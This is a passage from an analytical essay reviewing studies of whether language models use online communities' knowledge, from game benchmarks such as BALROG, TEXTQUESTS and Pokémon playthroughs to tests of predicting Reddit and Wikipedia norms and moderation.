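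The lower value of *r* is realistic for some games. In *ChronoPlay*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from the wikis and patch notes of three games that change after release. They used more than 100,000 posts by players to make the 6,400 questions realistic. They measured recall, the share of the relevant passages that a search program puts among its top three results. The best program overall had a recall of 34–38% for *Dune: Awakening*, 42–55% for *Dying Light 2* and 34–58% for *PUBG Mobile*, depending on the period. The Minecraft search returned five passages and had to find only one, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Another search program found at most 7% of the relevant passages for *Dune: Awakening*. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the game's many unusual names, such as "terrarium of muad'dib", may be the reason.

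Retrieval can give the wrong figure for the crossbow in several ways:

- The search may return players' posts instead of the patch notes. If it picked five of the 9,300 posts at random, there would be only about a 15% chance that any of them gave the new figure.
- Several patches may have changed the crossbow, and the search may return an earlier one. He and colleagues add each new announcement to their library without removing the old text, and the web works in much the same way.
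- The notes may give the size of the change instead of the new value. If they say "damage reduced by 25%" and the wiki already lists 45, a model that combines the two would answer 34.
- Developers may leave the change out of the notes, in which case players have to discover it by testing.
- The player may not have installed the patch, or may have an edition of the game that it does not affect. The old figure is then the right one.

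Even a model that gives the new figure may recommend the crossbow, because the guides it learned from predate the patch. The patch notes list what the developers changed, but players have to work out which weapon is now best. They may do this in voice chat or private groups before anyone writes a guide. This fits, on a small scale, Collins and Thorne's argument that new knowledge starts in conversation, although on a busy forum a guide may appear within a few days.

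Players also change what they ask about. In one period of *Dying Light 2*, the share of questions about gameplay mechanics rose from about 18% to 31%, and the best program's recall fell from 55% to 42%. He and colleagues think these questions are more complex, which makes the right pages harder to find. For *PUBG Mobile*, they replaced 34.4% of the questions in one period because the game had changed. In the next period they replaced 48.2% because players' interests had changed, though the game's content had not been updated.

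When He and colleagues gave the retrieved passages to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all six did significantly worse on questions about *PUBG Mobile* from the third period than on those from the first, even though retrieval had improved slightly. The researchers infer that the later questions took more reasoning. A single accuracy score for a game of this kind may therefore be out of date within months.

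### Card games and the limits of written rules

*Magic: The Gathering*, a trading-card game, is a harder test of mechanics because its rules are complete but difficult to apply. According to *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* (2020), the rules run to about 200 pages and there are more than 17,000 cards. Every significant tournament employs judges because players often misunderstand the rules. A model could have all the text it needs and still get the answer wrong by combining the rules incorrectly. Judges' rulings would be a good test of this, but published tests of how accurately language models answer such questions seem to be rare. The Minecraft results are a poor substitute because most of those questions asked for a single fact from one page.

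Strategy is even harder to mark. *UrzaGPT* (2025) tests language models on drafting, in which Magic players build a deck by choosing cards from a limited selection. The full game has no fast simulator, so the researchers could not play out large numbers of games to see which decks win. Instead, they compared the models' choices with those of human players. This measures agreement with the community, so a model that chose a better card than the players did would lose marks.

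The same work describes a simpler check than comparing a model's picks with players' card for card, which is whether the model stays within its deck's colours. Magic cards come in five colours, and most decks use only one or two, because a red card requires red mana, the resource used to play it. A model that keeps choosing cards outside its deck's colours has not learned to draft, even if it can describe the strategy well.

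## Whether a model that can explain a game can play it

Researchers call the difference between stating the right action and taking it a knowing-doing gap. A model has this gap if it describes drafting well but picks the wrong cards. The gap matters here because a model that only repeats other people's advice should fail to act on it.

A gap between explaining a game and playing it doesn't alone prove that the advice is borrowed. Collins can discuss gravitational-wave detectors without being able to build one, and nobody concludes that he is only repeating phrases. A stricter test needs a game in which players act by writing, as in some old computer games where they type commands such as "go north". If a model advises against eating rotten food and then types "eat", a lack of physical skill can't explain the mistake.

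### Beginners' mistakes in NetHack

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games and described a gap between explaining a game and playing it. The hardest game was NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The models read a description of their surroundings and a map made of keyboard characters, and replied with a command. The researchers scored progress using records of human games, so a score of 10% means about one in ten people who got that far went on to win. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, and seven of the 13 models scored zero.

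Seven models also answered five questions about beginners' mistakes. The researchers marked whether each model concluded that the action in each question was a bad idea, and whether it avoided that action in play. Two of the situations, using an invisibility wand on a monster and praying to an angry god, seldom came up. The table covers the other three and counts a partly correct conclusion as correct.

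| Mistake | Models that knew to avoid it | Of these, made the mistake | Models that did not know | Of these, made the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Climbing the stairs on the first level, which ends the game | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the models generally know what to avoid but struggle to use that knowledge consistently. The counts support this for rotten food. But all four models that knew to avoid overeating did so, and four of the six that climbed the stairs did not know this was a mistake. Much of the apparent gap between knowledge and play was therefore a lack of knowledge.

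Even the result for rotten food has another possible explanation. NetHack doesn't label an old corpse as rotten, so players have to remember how long ago the monster died. The models received only the 16 most recent observations, so they may have had knowledge of the rule but not the information needed to apply it.

### Acting without knowing

*FlashAdventure* (2025) made a similar comparison, inspired by *BALROG*, using 34 short adventure games that models played from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. People finished 97% of their games, in 26 minutes on average. The best AI systems finished two of the 34 within the limit of 1,000 steps.

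To find out whether the models had memorised the games, the researchers asked ten questions about particular scenes. GPT-4o's answers showed some prior knowledge on three, though some of it was mixed with invented details. Its answer about a murder mystery correctly included a boy on the street and a newspaper the player could get, but had the player buy the paper in a shop instead of getting it from the boy. Only one question revealed a knowing-doing gap. GPT-4o correctly answered that players could enter the tent in an escape game to find something, but it didn't enter the tent when it played.

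More often, the models answered a question wrongly but acted correctly in the game. GPT-4o did this on five questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered all ten wrongly, did it on four. Both took the right step with the newspaper boy, for example. The models may seem to have tacit knowledge because they could do what they couldn't describe, but a simpler explanation is that the questions came without a picture. A player who can see a boy selling newspapers has an obvious reason to talk to him. A quiz can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well a model will play.

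### What a written guide adds

A more direct way to measure the value of a community's knowledge is to give it to the model and see whether play improves. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this in *TEXTQUESTS* with 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Each model played once without help and once with the official hint booklets in its prompt. The booklets contain graded, often cryptic hints that players have to work out how to apply. The score is the average share of essential checkpoints that a model reached within 500 steps.

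| Model | Without booklets | With booklets | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 6.1 |

The leading models could evidently act on written advice, which counts against the idea that they only repeat it. Using a guide also seems to be a separate skill from playing without one, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini did about equally well without the booklets, but Gemini gained almost four times as much from them.

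The games are decades old and players have published solutions to them, so the models had probably trained on some of this advice. They still did far better when given the booklets, just as the models in the Minecraft test did when given pages from the wiki. A model may not be able to recall text from its training when that text would help.

Even with the booklets, the best models failed to reach about 30% of the checkpoints. Some of the failures had little to do with expertise. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed, which were still in the prompt. Phan and colleagues also found that, as the record of a game grew longer, models often mistakenly treated objects as already picked up.

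*FlashAdventure* includes a smaller test of the same kind, with hints that the researchers took from complete walkthroughs. In the murder mystery, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and all of them in 758 turns with hints. In *Computer Office Escape*, it failed to reach the first milestone even with hints. The first hint told it to look at the pattern of some books and click the matching pattern on a computer, but it apparently couldn't make out the pattern.

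### Seeing, remembering and keeping up

A model with all of a community's knowledge could still play badly if it misread the screen, forgot where it had been or reacted too slowly. *BALROG* gives some evidence for this. GPT-4o's average score fell from 32.3% to 22.6% when the researchers added a picture of the game to the text description. Its knowledge of the games was the same in both conditions, so the picture must have interfered with its play.

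Playing these games also takes memory. On average, people playing the games in *FlashAdventure* used a piece of information about 250 steps after finding it. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a store of clues and had it look regularly for places where each might help. This raised the average share of milestones it reached from 17.1% to 19.9%, but the model still finished only two games.

Timing adds a further difficulty when a game doesn't wait for the player. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze reports that the best models completed 0.48% of the games in VideoGameBench, an earlier test that used raw screenshots and real-time play. We can learn very little about expertise from a score that low, because a model that can't get through the opening never gets to use what it knows about the rest of the game.

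### Whose knowledge is in the harness

Developers often get around these weaknesses with a harness, software that sends the model information about the game, carries out its commands and may provide tools or advice. Harnesses have differed greatly among the well-known attempts to have models finish Pokémon games. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* points out that projects for other models typically gave much more help than the one for Claude.

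The blogger qingze examined nine open-source harnesses and found that just one gave the model only screenshots. Some described as relying on vision also read the player's exact position from the game's memory. The table lists common components of a harness and where the knowledge in each comes from.

| Component | What it gives the model | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Position, money, team and sometimes dialogue | Engineers who know how the game stores its data |
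| Navigation tool | A route to a chosen place | Engineers who programmed the route-finding |
| Advice in the prompt | Help with reading the graphics or getting unstuck | Developers, often after watching earlier attempts |
| Second model acting as a critic | Comments on the first model's notes and actions | The critic's own training |
| Notes | Whatever the model has chosen to record | The model's experience of playing |
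| Walkthrough or wiki | Routes, items and opponents | The community of players |

A completed game therefore shows what a model and its harness can do together. An extreme example is Jev, a decision-making system that is not a language model. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev finished the game in under a week by choosing from a list of options. Claude Opus 5 gave it advice when it got stuck.

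A model playing without the harness's tools may still have the community's knowledge from walkthroughs in its training data. Anthropic announced in 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. To check this, qingze built a harness that supplied only a screenshot and the model's own notes. In a run of 2,000 turns, Fable 5 won the game's first badge after 1,785 turns.

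The prompt told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. It still wrote down an errand involving "Oak's Parcel", including which city to visit and whom to talk to, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel. In this case, the model recalled what players had written and was able to act on it.

In qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, the same model and harness then played a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, for which the model had almost certainly seen no guide.

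| Measure over 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Text the model produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Without guides, Fable 5 made about a third as much progress and wrote nearly twice as much text. It still understood the story and learned from some of its mistakes. After losing a battle, it planned a rematch and won. It had the most trouble finding its way. At turn 456 it recognised that a building looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, but walked past it. A quest later sent it to the town's Pokémon Center, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where that was.

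The comparison doesn't show how much the guides helped, because the fan-made game also has harder maps and there was only one run of each game. As qingze acknowledges, a better test would use *FireRed* with its map rearranged, so that everything looked familiar but the remembered routes were wrong.

### Results that newer models have overtaken

The low scores in *BALROG* and *FlashAdventure* come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Claude finished *Pokémon Red* in 2026, after its developers had removed some of the earlier aids. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, these included a critic and hints about the graphics. *On getting unstuck* credits the success to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, along with some new tools. If that is right, earlier models had mostly lacked general ability, since players had long since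 published everything a model needed to know about *Pokémon Red*.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since completed *Portal*, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms, in 24 hours (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). It also cleared a starting area of the online game *World of Warcraft* in 40 minutes without dying. But it worked from the server's data and quest files, not from the screen (Downing, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*). The quest files contain much of what players would otherwise learn from a guide.

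Players have written a great deal about all of these games, so success in them can't show whether a model needs the community's help. *Baba Is You*, in which players solve puzzles by rearranging the rules, is more informative. In August 2026, the software company Quesma (2026) found large improvements in models' performance on the game's levels, but no sign that they had known the solutions beforehand.

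The best evidence comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, a wilderness board game that Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose partly because little about it is online. Models receive the rules and a card database, then play a text version repeatedly while keeping notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that they hardly improved over as many as 30 attempts, while an experienced player could score 20 of the 21 objectives.

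Their main weakness was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck runs out. The reported figures fit a simple formula, in which *f* is the average fatigue per round and the 1 presumably stands for the card a player draws:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*)

An expert keeps *f* to about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds. The two leading models averaged 2.1 and got fewer than eight. They had read the rule about fatigue but played as though it hardly mattered, which looks like a knowing-doing gap. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The improvement was larger when Epoch AI replaced it with a guide that gave more specific steps, so part of the problem was the original advice.

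By September, GPT-6 Astra had worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the same approach, but earlier models had played the card and missed this use. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the test would measure a wider range of skills. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. They have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives when it had ten attempts instead of two.

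This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only repeat what a community has already written. Collins could reply that *Earthborne Rangers*, like chess, has fixed rules, so a model can discover good play by trial and error. He could then keep his claim about conventions and other collective knowledge, but he would have to give it up for strategy in such games.

### Telling the explanations apart

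Chess would be a good game for comparing explanations with play, because players have written so much about it and a chess program can check both. A high rating wouldn't show that a model can explain its moves, since it can learn to play from lists of moves alone. A tester could ask about the early queen attack and then have the model play two versions of the position, with and without a knight defending the e5 pawn. If the model explains why the knight must defend that pawn before the g-pawn advances, and pushes the g-pawn only in the version with the knight, its play agrees with its explanation. These positions are familiar from beginners' guides, so the tester would also need pairs that nobody has written about.

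For longer games, researchers could keep the model, the harness and the number of turns the same, and change only what they add to the prompt. One version would add the community's guide, another would add an account of the game that the model wrote before playing, and a third would add an accurate description of each scene, with no advice. Comparing each version with unaided play would help separate three causes of failure.

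| Cause of failure | Community's guide | Model's own account | Accurate description of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Helps | Hardly helps | Hardly helps |
| The model has the knowledge but doesn't use it | Helps | Helps about as much | Hardly helps |
| The model misreads the scene | Hardly helps | Hardly helps | Helps |

Most failures probably have more than one cause, so the size of each improvement would matter more than whether there was one. The most suitable game would be one released after the model was trained, with a guide written by its players. The model could not have memorised either, so any benefit from the guide would have to come from reading it.

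## Whether models reproduce a community's norms

A community's norms, such as when it is rude to play on in a lost game, exist only in what its members expect of one another. Researchers test whether a model has learned these norms by comparing its output with how members rate behaviour, which comments they vote up and which ones their moderators delete.

Some norms are shared by most of a society, such as not singing at a job interview. A chess forum may add written rules, such as a ban on asking for help with a game still in progress. It also has unwritten habits. Regulars know which questions are too basic to answer, and they can tell whether a player who posts a won game wants help with it or wants to show it off. Society's norms appear throughout novels, advice columns and complaints, but a forum's habits may come up only on that forum, and mostly when somebody breaks one.

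### Everyday behaviour in a whole society

Models do best on norms that a whole society shares. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating of every scenario, then compared each model's average error with how far each participant's own ratings were from the average.

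| Model | Average error, in points | Participants further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Unlike the participants, the models could use decimals, but this made little difference. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people.

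A more serious problem is that the participants gave their own opinions, while the models estimated the average opinion. Someone who sincerely sees nothing wrong with whistling in a lift hasn't misjudged anything. A 2026 follow-up from the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Averaging many people's estimates cancelled much of the error because their mistakes differed, but averaging several models helped little because their mistakes were similar. Combining people's estimates with models' gave the best results.

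Some of the shared mistakes concern what people picture when they read a description. Participants rated reading in church at about 6.4, while GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the model interpreted this as reading a book during the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually bad manners but is the considerate way to talk during a film. These explanations are guesses, but both involve knowledge so ordinary that people have little reason to state it.

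The models are much less accurate about how one society differs from another. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three later models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models' estimates of which societies were stricter about a given behaviour correlated only weakly with the survey, with averages between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Writing the prompts in local languages helped only a little. None of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

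The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, their accuracy had a strong positive correlation with how often people named vulgarity as the main objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about differences in what counts as vulgar. Guidebooks, for example, warn travellers about kissing in public but seldom about reading a newspaper in the wrong place. If this explanation is right, how well models reproduce a norm depends heavily on whether people have written about it.

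The survey's sample is a weakness, since participants were volunteers and about 70% were students. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of all participants, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Models are likely to have the same trouble with a forum whose manners differ from the American average, and far less has been written about such a forum than about Algeria.

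### Matching the profile and matching the case

Suppose a forum responds to 70% of posts with hostility. A model could match the forum in aggregate, by responding with hostility about as often, or case by case, by responding with hostility to the same posts.

A model that ignores the content of posts and is hostile at random 70% of the time has a perfect aggregate match. It agrees with the forum when both are hostile or neither is, so the share of posts it gets right is:

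0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The table compares this model with three others.

| How the model behaves | Share of hostile responses | Posts on which it agrees with the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile at random 70% of the time | 70% | 58% |
| Always hostile | 100% | 70% |
| Hostile to exactly the posts members dislike | 70% | 100% |
| Friendly only to posts members dislike | 70% | 40% |

So a model that exactly matches the forum's overall mix of responses may agree with the forum on anywhere from 40% to 100% of posts. A model can also agree on more posts by matching the overall mix less closely, as the always-hostile model does. People who skim a simulated discussion, like the readers in *The Collective Turing Test*, mostly notice whether the overall mix looks right. A newcomer who wants to know how the forum would respond to a particular question needs a model that matches the forum on individual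 posts.

### How 207 forums reacted to pandemic news

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *HANDLE WITH CARE*, measured both kinds of match with a benchmark called CARE (Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation). They collected Reddit posts from 2020 that mentioned the coronavirus and linked to a news article. They took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post as the community's reaction. The final set contains 9,947 reactions to 2,166 articles in 207 communities.

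Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one comment per post using each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the headline and the first 500 characters of the article. The second added the community's name. The third also included the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step about the community's values and the news before writing.

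GPT-5 then labelled every comment, real or simulated, with a one-word tone such as "weary" or "sarcastic". The researchers sorted the tones into positive, negative and neutral or mixed attitudes. The hit rate is the share of simulated comments whose attitude matched the community's reaction to that post. A simulated comment's tone counted as an exact match if at least one real comment on the post had the same tone.

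| Model and prompt | Hit rate | Exact tone match | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 0.63 | 0.36 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with community's name | 0.62 | 0.35 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with description and reasoning | 0.60 | 0.31 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 0.59 | 0.31 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with community's name | 0.63 | 0.34 | 28.4% |
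| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with description and reasoning | 0.62 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| Real comments | – | – | 22.2% |

Naming the community in the prompt helped the models match communities in aggregate but barely changed their hit rates on single posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at reproducing which communities were gloomier than others and which varied most in their reactions. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more gradually and did best with reasoning.

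The difference is clearest with sarcasm. Without information about the community, both models were sarcastic far too often. With the fullest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro used sarcasm almost exactly as often as real members did, but its tone matched theirs on fewer posts than it had without that information. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models had learned how much sarcasm to produce but not which news would provoke it.

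The models' hit rates are better than they look, because members of a community don't all react alike. The models came close to the 0.68 that the most upvoted real comment on each post would score. Tones picked at random would score 0.40.

A second measure, which leaves more room for improvement, ranks all the posts from worst received to best and correlates the real ranking with the simulated one. The most upvoted comments scored 0.57. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when the prompt named the community. A model could make much of that gain by learning that some communities are gloomier than others, without responding to the news. Comparing posts within each community would show whether the model also got better at predicting how individual posts are received.

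The models also tended to be too negative about news that members had viewed neutrally or positively. Hindsight about the pandemic doesn't seem to be the reason, because this bias hardly changed with the most detailed prompt, the only one that gave the year as 2020.

Giving the models the community's name did not help everywhere. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the match in tone improved in 95 communities and got worse in 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it improved in 79 and got worse in 85. The researchers don't try to explain which communities gained. With only about ten posts per community, a single comment could shift a community's score by ten percentage points, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

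The benchmark covers one subject in one unusual year, and both models come from the same company. The tone labels also come from another model, GPT-5. Three people checked its labels for 207 comments and accepted 96.6% of them, but accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently. A forum's reaction to a pandemic may also reveal little about its own habits, because most people had feelings about lockdowns. Chess players' reactions to a premature push of the g-pawn would be more specific to their community.

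### Forums populated by models

In CARE, models wrote one comment at a time, whereas *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) used a model to simulate a whole forum. The simulation was based on the technology section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit whose users leaned towards the far right. The researchers chose Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual restraints on offensive language, because ordinary assistants are too polite for such a forum. They gave each simulated user an age, an education, political views, interests and a set tendency towards hostility. They ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared the results with 30 periods of the same length on the real forum.

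An automatic classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Measure over 30 days | Simulated forum | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Average toxicity of opening posts | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average toxicity of comments | 0.16 | about 0.20 |
| Threads started by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |

The simulation had about as many users and threads as the real forum, and 99.6% of its topics resembled a real one. This was partly because the researchers had set the rates of activity from Voat data and supplied links that Voat users had shared.

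On the real forum, people usually opened a thread with a fairly neutral post and became hostile in the replies. The simulated users were far more hostile in their opening posts and milder in their replies. Their overall hostility was also somewhat too high, but researchers can adjust that easily. In a shorter experiment, describing the users more neutrally cut average toxicity by almost half. Shifting hostility from opening posts to replies requires a sense of what each kind of post is for.

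The simulated forum also had hardly any regulars. On Voat, a few very active people started nearly a third of the threads, and pairs of users met again more often than in the simulation. The simulated users had no memory of earlier conversations and saw at most three previous items in a thread, so they could not have learned a local habit from a regular or held a grudge against one. Giving them a memory would better test whether norms can develop among models.

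In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate individual members of r/science, a strictly moderated forum. They gave a model a thread and some of a user's earlier comments, and asked it to write that user's next comment. The model usually got the form right, matching whether the comment was a question or a statement in about 91% of cases and the level of formality in about 74%. It was much worse at emotion. It expressed too little joy and too much anger, and matched the presence or absence of anger in only about 54% of cases.

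Another version of the task also showed the model the replies to the missing comment. An angry comment tends to get angry replies, so the replies should have been a strong clue, but accuracy for anger and joy hardly changed. The study is preliminary, covers one forum and tests Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was already very old when the paper appeared in August 2026. Even so, its results resemble those for the much newer Gemini models in CARE, which were also too negative.

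### Written rules and the judgement they need

Including a community's written rules in the prompt should make a model's task easier, but many rules tell an outsider very little. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) quotes one from a Reddit forum: "Rule 1: don't be a dick". People can follow it only if they already know what the forum counts as being a dick.

Wikipedia explains its rules much more fully. Its neutrality policy comes with tutorials, examples and answers to common questions, and editors have argued over how to apply it for more than twenty years. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether three models could apply the policy's guidance on biased language. The models judged 300 passages, half of them flagged by editors as biased and half the editors' corrected versions.

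The best accuracy was 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the policy itself or ten examples of editors' decisions to the prompt made no significant difference. Models relied too much on loaded words. For example, GPT-4 flagged a passage for stating an opinion as fact when the passage only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it that a passage was biased and asked for a rewrite. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Leaving aside very common words, the editors cut about two words per passage and added one, while GPT-4 cut six and added eight. In one case, an editor had deleted only "unfortunately", but GPT-4 made many other changes too.

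The researchers also showed pairs of rewrites to 147 people from a crowdsourcing site, without saying who had written which. These people considered GPT-4's version more neutral in about 70% of comparisons, and they also tended to find it more fluent. Readers from outside the community thus preferred the version that departed further from its practice. Developers who train models on outsiders' preferences risk teaching them to depart from that practice too.

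The editors were not always right either. In an article about a herbal medicine clinic, one editor changed "can treat" to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. GPT-4 suggested "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another, and both seem closer to the written policy. When a model's revision differs from an editor's, the model may have learned the rule but not how the community applies it, or the editor may have made a mistake. The test can't distinguish these cases because it treats a single editor's revision as correct. The models tested are also several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

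Moderators' decisions on Reddit show a similar gap between rules and practice. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT predict which comments moderators had removed from 97 forums. They compared it with BERT, a much smaller language model they trained on each forum's past removals. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of removals a model catches with the share of its predicted removals that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

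| Forum | ChatGPT with forum's name | ChatGPT with name and rules | BERT trained on past removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 97 forums | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| r/Games | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

On average, the written rules didn't help. Kim and colleagues explain that about 70% of violations are insults, spam and similar content, which ChatGPT recognises without being told. For more specific rules, it's often hard to tell from the wording what moderators will remove. The rules did help in r/Games and r/fantasyfootball, but a model that had seen past decisions still did far better. Gong and colleagues found much the same with academic journals, where a small model trained on editors' decisions did better than large ones given written criteria.

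BERT's lead may be somewhat inflated because the removed comments came from a period of ten or eleven months, while most of the others came from October and November 2016. Words connected with passing news stories could have helped BERT predict removals by indicating when a comment was written rather than what the moderators disliked about it. No model could match every decision, because moderators disagree among themselves, which is the subject of *The Gray Area* (2026).

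Some norms are hard for a model to follow even if it knows them. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five Reddit forums where people recovering from opioid use support one another. They took explicit norms from the forums' rules and inferred implicit ones from earlier research and differences between the highest- and lowest-rated replies. Another model then judged replies written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. About 85% avoided overloading the reader with information and 60% offered reassurance. But 35% gave the kind of directive advice the forums discourage, and 40% did not fit what the person had asked for.

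Members of these forums also expect people who offer support to share their own experiences. A model can describe this norm accurately, but it can imitate a reply that follows the norm only by inventing a past. Knowing the community better would not solve this, because following the norm requires having been through something similar.

### Jokes and what they require of a reader

Votes are probably the best large-scale evidence of a community's unwritten habits. A forum's members can vote down a stupid question, a boast or a stale joke without explaining why. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used votes to test whether models recognise what a particular forum values. They took 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums, half from the top 5% of their forum's scores and half from the bottom 70%.

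The researchers measured the chance that a model would rank a highly rated comment above a lower-rated one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best general model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when the prompt described the forum and included the comment being answered. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 0.71 after training on examples from the forums. A model of another type, trained separately for each forum, scored 0.74 without seeing the preceding comment. Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their scores.

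With simple prompts, the general models rejected more than 80% of the comments that members had valued. This may be partly because the researchers asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, even though half of the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally would have answered "no" nearly every time.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments as lacking effort. In gaming forums, it rejected inside jokes as irrelevant. It also accepted comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of expert forums such as r/AskHistorians. The general models evidently applied the same standard everywhere, favoring comments that resembled a careful answer from an assistant. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and votes depend partly on timing, since early comments get more of them.

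Taking a joke literally can be a worse mistake than dismissing it. In July 2023, members of the *World of Warcraft* forum on Reddit suspected that a gaming site was using AI to turn their threads into articles. One of them posted a delighted message about the arrival of "Glorbo", which does not exist, and added a wish that some bot-run news site would write about it. Others joined in with invented details. The site, run by a company called Z League, soon published an article about players' excitement over Glorbo that quoted the sentence about bots.

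To get the joke, regulars had to know that the game had no Glorbo and recognise the exaggerated enthusiasm as a way of baiting the site. Knowing the game would not have been enough for a model. To a model with old information, Glorbo looks just like a real addition, such as the copper horse armour in Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test. A player can check the patch notes or notice that the replies are too enthusiastic to be sincere.

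Current models may well recognise Glorbo because so many people have since written about the hoax. Those explanations turned a local joke into public knowledge, but they don't help a model identify the next invented creature.

Search summaries have also presented jokes as serious advice, even when the jokes weren't aimed at a machine. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews included advice to mix non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted about eleven years earlier. The written record contained the full comment but no statement that it was a joke, because nobody reading the thread would have needed one.

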